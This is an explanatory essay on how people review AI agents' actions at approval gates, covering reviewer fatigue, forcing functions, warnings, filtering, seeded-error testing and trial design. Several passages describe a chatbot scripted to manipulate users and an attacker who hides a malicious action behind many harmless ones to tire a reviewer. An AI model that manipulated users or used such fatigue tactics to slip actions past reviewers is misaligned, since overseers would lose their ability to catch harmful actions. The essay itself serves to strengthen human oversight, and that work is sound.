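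The doctors had also learned the guidelines at the start of the study, so a doctor who has to explain prescribing an antibiotic for a cold may change her mind without looking anything up. The developer with the migration has no such guideline to remember and would have to open the configuration file.

Colleagues who later treated the same patient could also see the doctor's justification, or see that there was none. Brown and colleagues list concern for reputation as one way such prompts are supposed to work, but a developer who works alone would have no reputation to protect.

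Some requests at approval gates are much more like antibiotics for a cold. Examples are a permanent permission to run any Python script, a migration of live records without a recent backup, or a merge when the tests have failed. The organisation can decide in advance that these are usually wrong, each should be fairly rare, and the reviewer has a safer option, such as approving the script once or making the backup first. Blocking them would be a stronger safeguard, but it would also stop the occasional justified exception. If a team asks for a reason only in these cases, and colleagues read the answers, some reviewers will probably make the backup just to avoid explaining why they haven't. The records will then be as safe as if those reviewers had thought it through.

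## Do delays, first guesses and harder-to-ignore warnings work better?

A required rationale makes the reviewer put her thinking into words. Software can also try to make her think without asking for an explanation, by delaying its advice, asking for her own answer first, or blocking the risky button until she has looked at the most important line.

### Three ways to interrupt a quick answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step added at the moment of decision to interrupt a habitual judgement so that the person thinks it through. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on people who took advice from an AI system. In the first, people answered before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the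 AI was processing the image. In the third, the advice stayed hidden until they clicked a button.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. The researchers simulated the AI and made it overlook the main source of carbohydrates on a quarter of the questions. For comparison, some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and some had no advice. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove on the questions the AI got wrong.

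| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |
| Made another mistake | | 27% | 26% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage from the bad advice. People who saw no advice still did much better on these questions. The three versions did not differ significantly, so these results don't show that answering first works better than a delay or a button.

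Forcing did not improve results over the whole set of questions. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that they did about five percentage points worse when it was right. That loss may be due to chance, but it matters for approvals because agents are wrong much less often than this AI was. If the advice were wrong 1% of the time, the same effects would mean about 26 extra mistakes on good advice for every piece of bad advice corrected. Those mistakes would be worth accepting to protect a live database, but not to check edits to a web page.

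Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average they also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance. The stronger evidence of dislike is that people who did well when the AI's advice was wrong tended to trust the system less and were less keen to use it. Some of that lower trust is reasonable, since someone who has just caught an AI in several mistakes should trust it less.

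Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition) with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which may be due to chance. On the easier test of spotting the right ingredient, both groups improved a lot, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others. Whether forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking therefore depends on the measure used.

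For a developer who gets 100 prompts a day, a 30-second wait on each would add up to 50 minutes. The participants could study the meal while they waited, but the developer might well switch to another window. The button is easier to adapt. An approval box could show the command first and reveal the agent's description only if the developer asks for it, much as Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its own classifier.

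### Later tests

Results since 2021 have been mixed. In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (2026), Vejandla, Ray and colleagues tested three forcing designs on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with help from a biased AI. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the designs reduced the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

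Another approach is to show only part of the AI's solution, so that the person has to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). People followed wrong answers less often with a partial solution than with no explanation. They did so even less often with the complete solution, apparently because it gave them everything they needed to check the answer.

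Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran their own experiment, which comes close to comparing a written response with a plain warning. They built a tool that monitors chatbot conversations and uses an animated dog to warn users when the chatbot seems to be manipulating them. 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. The table shows how often people in three of the five groups followed the manipulative recommendations.

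| Group | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, with a written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning made a significant difference. The group that had to reply in writing fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Each group had only 30 people, so the written reply could have helped a little, done nothing or weakened the warning. The researchers suggest that writing a reply may distract people from the message they are replying to, but they did not measure attention. They also suggest that people who must reflect on a choice may end up rationalising it, which would fit the research on commitment described earlier.

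Two of the other groups had a briefing on manipulation before they started, and neither followed the recommendations significantly less often than people with no warning. Most participants never reported a manipulative message, although the tool let them. Even the group whose warning worked was no more aware of manipulation afterwards, and its members could not say what they had resisted. If reviewers behave like this, their written reasons will be a poor record of what made them reject an action.

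For AI agents, the most relevant experiment concerns plans, the lists of steps that an AI system proposes before or while it does a job. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use an AI system for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. A control group answered no questions.

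The questions about assumptions reduced acceptance of flawed output the most, and they did not make the work feel more demanding. Adding the "what if" questions brought no benefit and may have done harm. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an organisation that relied on reviewers' preferences to choose such measures could choose badly.

This gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that approval screens include a question about assumptions. But a writer can find what is wrong with a draft by reading it, while the developer may have to open several files to test one assumption.

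### Answering before the machine does

Reviewers can routinely record their own answer before seeing the AI's. For example, a pathologist examines a tissue sample and enters "cancer" or "no cancer" before the software shows its reading. The diagnosis stands if the two agree, but if they differ, she looks again and can change her answer, and the record keeps both versions. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after making their own decision.

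With this method, the pathologist does the whole job every time, so the software may make her more accurate but can't save her much work. The method also can't catch an error that she and the software both make, because a case gets no further review when they agree.

Making a first guess suits diagnosis because the clinician sees the same image as the software, is trained to read it and has only a few possible answers to choose from. When her answer differs from the software's, at least one of them is wrong, so a second look is worthwhile. An official judging whether a suspect is high or low risk is in a similar position.

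The developer has no shell command of her own to compare with the agent's, because she delegated the task to avoid working one out. If she did write one, she would learn little from a difference, because many commands can do the same job. She can still write down beforehand what the migration should do, and software could then run the script on a disposable copy of the database and show her whether it does that. This takes more engineering than a text box, but it tests the command instead of relying on an opinion about it.

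### Warnings that make people look

Computer security researchers have studied careless clicking for much longer than AI researchers have. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) tested designs that draw the eye to the most important line in a dialog box. Some also blocked the risky choice for a moment, so that people had to deal with that line before they could continue.

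In one experiment, people repeatedly saw the same kind of dialog box with nothing useful in its highlighted line, until the line changed to show information they needed. People whose box had been blocking the risky choice were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who had seen an ordinary box. The experiment resembles an approval gate, where a dangerous request also arrives after a long run of harmless ones. The repetition took place within one experiment, though, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last through months of daily use.

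This kind of design can highlight only information the software has. For a migration, the developer would first need a tool that looks up the database's address and displays it. The box could then keep "Yes" inactive until she clicked the database's name. That would take about a second and, unlike a ten-second lock on the whole box, would direct her to the fact the decision depends on.

Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer, using brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell but partly recovered overnight. It fell much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance. In a separate three-week experiment on people's own phones, users heeded permission warnings less and less as they installed apps, but the decline was slower for those whose warnings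 varied.

So changing the prompt may provide some of the intended benefits of rotation without a second reviewer or a handover. The overnight recovery also fits the case for breaks better than the case for weeks-long postings. But developers approve commands far more often than people install apps, and a developer who sees a hundred prompts a day would soon have seen every variation many times. A colour that always meant "delete" would also be more useful to her than one that changed at random, so it is probably better to vary the border or layout and keep meaningful signals the same.

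The timing of a warning matters too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which people often disregarded messages that interrupted another task, but did so much less when the same messages came at a quieter moment. An agent could hold its less urgent requests until the developer finishes typing, which would delay it by a few minutes but might make her more likely to read them.

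### A stop that delayed treatment

When people ignore warnings, designers may make them almost impossible to override. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this approach at two Philadelphia hospitals in a trial published as *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. In one group, doctors who ordered both drugs together got an alert that nearly blocked the order.

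After 57% of the alerts, doctors did not reorder the drug, compared with 14% of comparable orders in the control group. But two patients who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin got their drug late, and the researchers ended the trial early.

There were only four delays among nearly 200 alerts, and the alert may have prevented some serious bleeding. Because the trial stopped early, it is unclear whether the alert would have done more good than harm. Refusing an action at an approval gate can also cause harm. If an agent has copied customer addresses into a new table and the next step is blocked, the service may stay broken until someone lifts the block.

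The antibiotic trial reduced needless prescriptions with much less friction than a near-block, using a box that doctors could leave empty. Going without an antibiotic also does no harm to a patient with a cold, but may badly harm one with a serious infection. A near-block is therefore easiest to justify where waiting is safe. Elsewhere it needs a quick override, such as a named colleague who can lift it within minutes at any hour.

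### Asking less often

These measures make each request take more effort. The opposite approach is to send the reviewer fewer requests, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) tries to work out how many to send. In its model, an AI "guard" scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions past the guard but gives the person more to read.

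The model's reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity. Each review after that lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If her capacity is 25, she reaches that minimum at her 65th review. The paper applied this rule to 125 coding-agent actions that its author had labelled by hand.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through | If she gets everything |
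|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending the reviewer everything is worse than sending her about two-thirds. But her fatigue is simulated using a curve the author chose, and the paper acknowledges that the result follows from that curve. The paper also compares the judgements of three "reviewers", which were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict characters. They agreed only moderately about what was risky.

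The best share of around two-thirds is also a poor guide for choosing settings, because the author deliberately chose hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The best share would be far smaller where almost all requests are harmless.

The same model shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. Suppose her capacity is 25 requests and the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. If a guard forwards 88% of harmless actions to her, she has already read 44 when the malicious one arrives, and she approves it about 40% of the time. If the guard forwards only 26%, she has read 13 and catches it. The attacker would then need about 100 harmless actions to start tiring her, so sending her fewer requests makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

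In an invented example of a more typical agent, 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The reviewer has a capacity of 25 and tires as the model assumes. A filter can pick out 50 requests for her, including 8 of the harmful ones.

| | Requests she reads | Harmful ones among them | Harmful ones she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Filter | 50 | 8 | 7.0 |

The filter lets two harmful requests run without review, but the total caught nearly triples. Even a filter that sent reviewers only three of the ten harmful requests would do slightly better than no filter.

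The weak point is the assumption that a fresh reviewer never errs. If she caught 17% of the harmful requests when fresh and 5% when tired, as Anthropic's testers did, she would catch about 1.4 of the 10 with the filter and 0.5 without it. Reviewing fewer requests would still help her, but most harmful requests would get through either way. Yan's participants were also no stricter when they had fewer prompts.

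Asking people for fewer judgments produced a measured gain in a different kind of work, fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested an AI system that checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People working without help were right 80.6% of the time, even when several of them voted on each sentence. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people's votes decided the other 280.

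The improvement came from sending people the cases they got right more often than the AI did (71.3% against 60.5%). Fatigue played no part in the comparison. Relying on a machine's confidence is also dangerous, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences it was confident about, which no person would have seen. An agent that is wrongly confident it is working on the test copy would make the same kind of mistake, so for irreversible actions it is safer to have a fixed rule about what must go to a person than to rely on the agent's own doubts. Anthropic's auto mode at least leaves the judgement to a separate classifier.

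### Making the answer easier to find

Reviewers might also check more if checking took less work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, 2023). How readily people accepted wrong advice depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money they could earn by being right. They seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If so, many explanations fail because reading them is no easier than doing the task.

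People look at evidence when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's verdict about a factual claim or do more research, and could open two source documents with a click. They overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. In an earlier study cited in the paper, the sources were links to outside websites, and people opened any of them only 22 to 28% of the time. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because participants in the 2026 study had little to do except check claims, and the information people call useful may not be what changed their minds.

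Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what the software shows them. Jain and colleagues varied how much help the AI gave human raters. When raters saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better on the doubtful sentences, and the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and by then the versions that included the AI's verdict had become harmful.

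An approval box built on this principle would show the database's address, the time of the last backup and the lines of the script that delete anything, with no assurance from the agent that the step is safe. In the earlier effort calculation, opening the configuration file took a reviewer 40 seconds and was worth the effort only if the chance of error was above 7.4%. If the address is in the box and takes three seconds to read, that threshold falls to about 0.6%. She then has a reason to check a request with a 1% chance of being wrong, even if nobody makes her.

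## How can an organisation test whether its safeguards work?

An organisation that starts rotating its reviewers or requiring them to give reasons will want to know whether the reviewers now catch more harmful actions. Its approval system probably already logs how often reviewers reject an action, how long they take and what they write. These figures are easy to collect, but each can look normal even when reviewers miss most of the harmful actions. A more direct test is to plant requests with known faults among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch.

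### What an approval log can show

The override rate at an approval gate is the share of actions that reviewers reject. It has the same flaw as the approval rate, because it can be low when the reviewer is careless or when the agent is good. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. If 2% of actions are harmful, she rejects 2.8% of all actions. If an update to the agent cuts the harmful share to 0.5%, her override rate halves to 1.4%, although she is as careful as before.

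A high override rate is ambiguous too. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly has a flawed design and should not be in use. The override rate is most useful as a warning sign. If it drops suddenly when nobody has changed the agent, or if one reviewer's rate differs widely from that of colleagues who see the same requests, someone should find out why.

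*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that agreement with a machine also includes cases where the person would have given the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore record people's own answers first and count how often they switch to the machine's. Suppose an official's first answers match a risk tool's on 90 of 100 suspects, and her final answers match on 95. She switched in five of the ten disagreements, which is more informative than the 95% agreement rate, though she may have been right to switch. This method can't be applied to the developer approving a shell command, who has no first answer to compare.

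Response times can expose the clearest cases of approval without review, since nobody can read a 40-line migration script in two seconds. But a reviewer who takes 90 seconds may have been answering an email, and a familiar command may need only a glance. Checking whether the same reviewer takes longer over serious requests than over routine ones is more useful. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people verify what they are told, for instance by opening sources. A record that a reviewer opened the configuration file is better evidence of review than how long the approval box stayed on screen, although the reviewer may have opened the file without reading it.

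The length of a written reason shows very little, and reviewers will write more if they know that length is measured. The quality of a reason is hard to score, as the doctors' free-text reasons showed. Checking specific claims against the system's records is easier and shows whether the reviewer got the facts right, but not whether the decision was good.

### Defects that surface later

Defects matter more than any figure in the log because the approval gate exists to prevent them. But they are few and slow to appear. Their count also rises when the agent gets worse, users report more problems or somebody looks harder, even if the reviewers haven't changed. And defects come only from approved actions, so counting them doesn't show how many good actions the reviewers rejected.

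An organisation can look for defects by auditing a random sample of past decisions. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and calls for both positive and negative outcomes in the sample. Suppose 10 in 1,000 requests are harmful and a reviewer approves half of them. An audit of 10% of her decisions would find, on average, one bad approval for every 2,000 requests she reviews. The audit would find more bad approvals if it sampled risky actions more heavily.

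*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, proposes a different use of past work. Reviewers would try to reconstruct a finished job: what happened, why, what evidence the agents used, and where a person could have intervened. Their accuracy and speed would show whether they can follow what the agents do. A reviewer who can't follow a job with the whole record available is unlikely to judge one of its steps well from an approval prompt.

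### How to plant an error

The best source of realistic planted faults, or seeded errors, is the organisation's own incidents and near misses. In the migration example, the fault could be an address that points to the live database instead of the test copy. The fault has to be visible wherever a careful reviewer would look, including the configuration file, or nobody could pass the test. The faults should also vary in difficulty, because an average catch rate would not show whether reviewers caught every obvious fault and missed every subtle one.

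A seeded error must never take effect. The safest method is for the approval software to intercept the reviewer's answer, so that nothing runs if she approves the request. A rejection shouldn't reach the agent either, since the agent might abandon a sound plan because of a fault it didn't introduce. Once the reviewer has answered, the software can tell her about the test and show her the original request for a real decision.

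The organisation should hide the errors by placing them at random and giving them the same layout and wording as real requests. It must also decide beforehand what counts as a catch. Rejecting the action clearly counts, and asking a colleague about the suspicious address might too. Approving the action with a worried comment shouldn't count, because the migration would still have run.

Scoring a reviewer also requires a false-alarm rate, so someone with enough time must check a sample of her real rejections. If she hears about a miss soon afterwards, she can learn from it while she still remembers why she approved the action.

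### False bombs at airports

Airports have used this method for decades under the name threat image projection. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4% of them. In the procedure Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the screener gets a message when she has caught a projected threat, missed one or raised an alarm when there was none. After a catch, she inspects the bag again without the projection. If she raised the alarm over something real, a colleague searches the bag.

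Scoring a screener fairly takes about 100 projected threats, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. That number gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners rather than luck. This held provided the average hit rate stayed below 90%, because when screeners catch nearly everything, their scores vary too little to tell them apart.

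A reliability of 0.7 is enough for judging groups. For decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 projected threats, and reaching 0.9 nearly 390, by the standard formula that relates reliability to test length. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day, with one seeded error in every 200, would need 200 working days to see 100 seeded errors and more than three years to see 390.

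Scores on projected threats also predicted performance in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This result is important because an earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another. It suggests that artificial faults can measure people's skill at catching real ones, at least when the two look alike.

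Fake threats projected into X-ray images of baggage don't always look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and some lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those inside bags. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch.

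An organisation can test its reviewers by planting faults in the AI requests they review. Most of these faults should go inside complicated requests, where an attacker or a confused agent might plausibly leave one. A bare command to delete everything is too easy to spot to be a good test. Some faults should still go into simple requests, or reviewers will learn that those are always safe.

Projected threats also affect the performance they measure. Screeners see threats more often, which may keep them alert and is one reason airports use projected threats. The same would apply to people who review AI actions, so their catch rate may be higher during a testing programme than without one. An organisation that stopped the programme after good results could lose part of the benefit.

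### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who use AI advice. In a reliance drill, an investigator discreetly adds a mistake to the AI's output, either by hand or by instructing the model to mislead. Users pass if they notice and reject the mistake, but those who accept it may be over-reliant. The paper defines over-reliance as following the AI on a problem the user would have solved better alone.

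Hunter and colleagues' main example is a doctor who checks AI-drafted emails to patients. About one draft in 1,000 would contain a small but medically important error, and the email system would block sending during the drill. Doctors could suspend drills if a message was urgent. Where a false statement is always too dangerous, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would run drills only in a separate training environment. This is safer but less realistic, because people there know nothing is at stake.

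A doctor who missed the planted error would get a warning, and repeated failures could lead to a training course. If many doctors missed it, the organisation would change the procedure or even withdraw the AI. Responding to failures across many doctors seems better founded than responding to one doctor's failures. If one draft in 1,000 contained a planted error, a doctor who checks 50 drafts a day would see one a month. She would need more than eight years to reach the 100 events that airport screeners needed for a minimally reliable score.

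Failing a drill doesn't prove that a reviewer relies too much on the AI. A developer who has never used a library may approve a faulty call to it, but she might have made the same mistake herself. To tell whether over-reliance is the cause, an organisation has to know how she performs unaided. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people to make themselves, mainly to preserve their skills, and those decisions could also show how well they perform without the AI.

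Hunter and colleagues outline an experiment but report no results. Roughly 150 or more medical students would each answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would have no AI, a second would have AI advice, and a third would have AI advice and one or two drills followed by feedback. If drills helped, the third group should accept less bad advice than the second without rejecting more good advice. The experiment would show whether a drill changes behaviour for the rest of the hour, but not whether the change lasts until the following month.

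### Setting a limit on load

An organisation can also use catch rates from many reviewers to find out how much work is too much. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the research centre CASRA, describes one study in which the catch rate of airport screeners with a high workload dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to set a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. It also advises tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they override the agent or pass a request to someone else, and how many seeded errors they catch. When the load exceeds the limit, the system would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

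The Gradient Institute gives no figure for the limit on reviewers' workload, and the right limit probably differs between shell commands and custody decisions. To measure how workload affects reviewers, it suggests having experts examine a set of past requests with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with what reviewers caught at normal speed. If reviewers also find the faults when given more time, the problem is workload. If they still miss them, they need training or better information, and a lower limit won't help much.

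### Objections from reviewers

Reviewers may reasonably dislike an employer that tries to trick them. Hunter and colleagues accept that drills could make people anxious, and recommend monitoring morale and debriefing people. An employer can also announce the programme without revealing when the errors will appear. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that projected threats measured their performance, and the scores were still informative.

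How an organisation uses test results matters more than whether it keeps the tests secret. European rules require extra training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. An organisation with only ten results per reviewer has no statistical basis for doing either. It would do better to report results for whole groups, which would also show managers less personal data.

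People can game the test by learning to recognise the seeded errors or warning each other about them. The airport in the 2025 study replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and an organisation could do the same with its seeded errors. It could also check the scores against an occasional covert test, in which a colleague tries to get a realistic harmful change approved through the normal process. Some users may avoid drills by turning to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues suggest explaining the risks of those tools, but people who feel persecuted by the drills may not listen.

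A reviewer who has seen many tests may also mistake a real attack for another test, reject the command and tell nobody. Immediate feedback reduces this risk. If she rejects a command and the software doesn't identify it as a test, she knows she has to report it.

### A trial of rotation and required reasons

An organisation could test both safeguards in one trial. Half the reviewers would rotate between agents on a fixed schedule, and the rest would stay with the same agents. Half of the rotating reviewers and half of the others would have to write a reason before approving or rejecting an action. This produces four groups: neither safeguard, rotation alone, reasons alone, and both.

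The organisation should assign reviewers to groups at random, because people who volunteer to rotate may be more conscientious from the start. Every group should see the same mix of seeded errors, spread evenly over the trial, and get the same feedback. The organisation should compare reviewers by the group it assigned them to, even if some skipped a rotation. Otherwise, the busiest people might drop out of the rotating group and make it look better than it is.

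The main outcome would be the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. The drawbacks to measure would be false alarms, time and missed deadlines. Time has to include handovers and learning about a new agent, as well as the seconds spent at the approval box. Whoever checks the rejected requests for false alarms shouldn't know which group the reviewer was in.

Before the test starts, the organisation should decide how many extra false alarms it will accept for each additional harmful request caught. Suppose 10 in 1,000 requests are harmful, and a safeguard raises the catch rate from 50% to 70% and the false-alarm rate by one percentage point. Reviewers would catch two more harmful requests and reject about ten more harmless ones.

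### How many seeded errors does it take?

By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the catch rates in two groups, the number of seeded errors that each group needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% requires about 90 errors per group (7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)²).

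The formula treats every result as independent, but careful reviewers catch far more errors than careless ones, so results from the same person are correlated. Correcting for this means multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person. With 10 errors each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 170 errors and 17 reviewers. The last column of the table assumes one seeded error in every 200 requests.

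| Catch rates to tell apart | Errors per group if independent | Errors per group, 10 per reviewer | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 170 | 34,000 |
| 15% and 30% | 118 | 220 | 45,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 384 | 730 | 146,000 |

In the first row, each reviewer handles 2,000 requests, which takes 20 working days at 100 a day. That may be too short to test a rotation meant to prevent habits that build up over months.

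The four-group design needs about 34 reviewers in total, instead of the 68 it would take to compare the groups one by one, because the organisation can use the same people to measure both safeguards. To measure the effect of rotation, it compares everyone who rotates with everyone who doesn't, whether or not they write reasons. It measures the effect of reasons in the same way. Detecting a 20-point difference between one safeguard's effect with and without the other would take about four times as many errors as measuring one safeguard's overall effect.

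Seeding more false requests shortens the trial. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a group would need about 5,900 requests instead of 34,000. But the extra false requests would take up more of the reviewers' time and probably make them more alert than usual.

### When the team is too small

A small team can't make up for its size by running the trial longer. With a correlation of 0.1, each extra error shown to the same reviewer adds less information than the last, and a group of nine or fewer would never reach 80% power to detect a difference between 50% and 70%, however many errors each person saw.

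A team of ten could instead test required reasons in a separate drill. Each person would review recorded requests in random order, required to give a reason for some decisions but not others. Because each person's results with the requirement are compared with their own results without it, differences between careful and careless reviewers largely cancel out. If the requirement helps everyone to a similar degree, about 90 seeded errors under each condition, or nine per person, should be enough.

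People in a drill know they are looking for faults, which probably also helped the browser-game players do better than Anthropic's testers. A drill is therefore better for comparing two versions of an approval box than for estimating how many harmful actions reviewers catch on an ordinary day.

Rotation is harder to test this way because reviewers' habits take weeks to form, so a test lasting an afternoon won't show them. Small teams would have to pool their results with those of other organisations, after agreeing on the rotation schedule, the types of seeded error and what counts as a catch.
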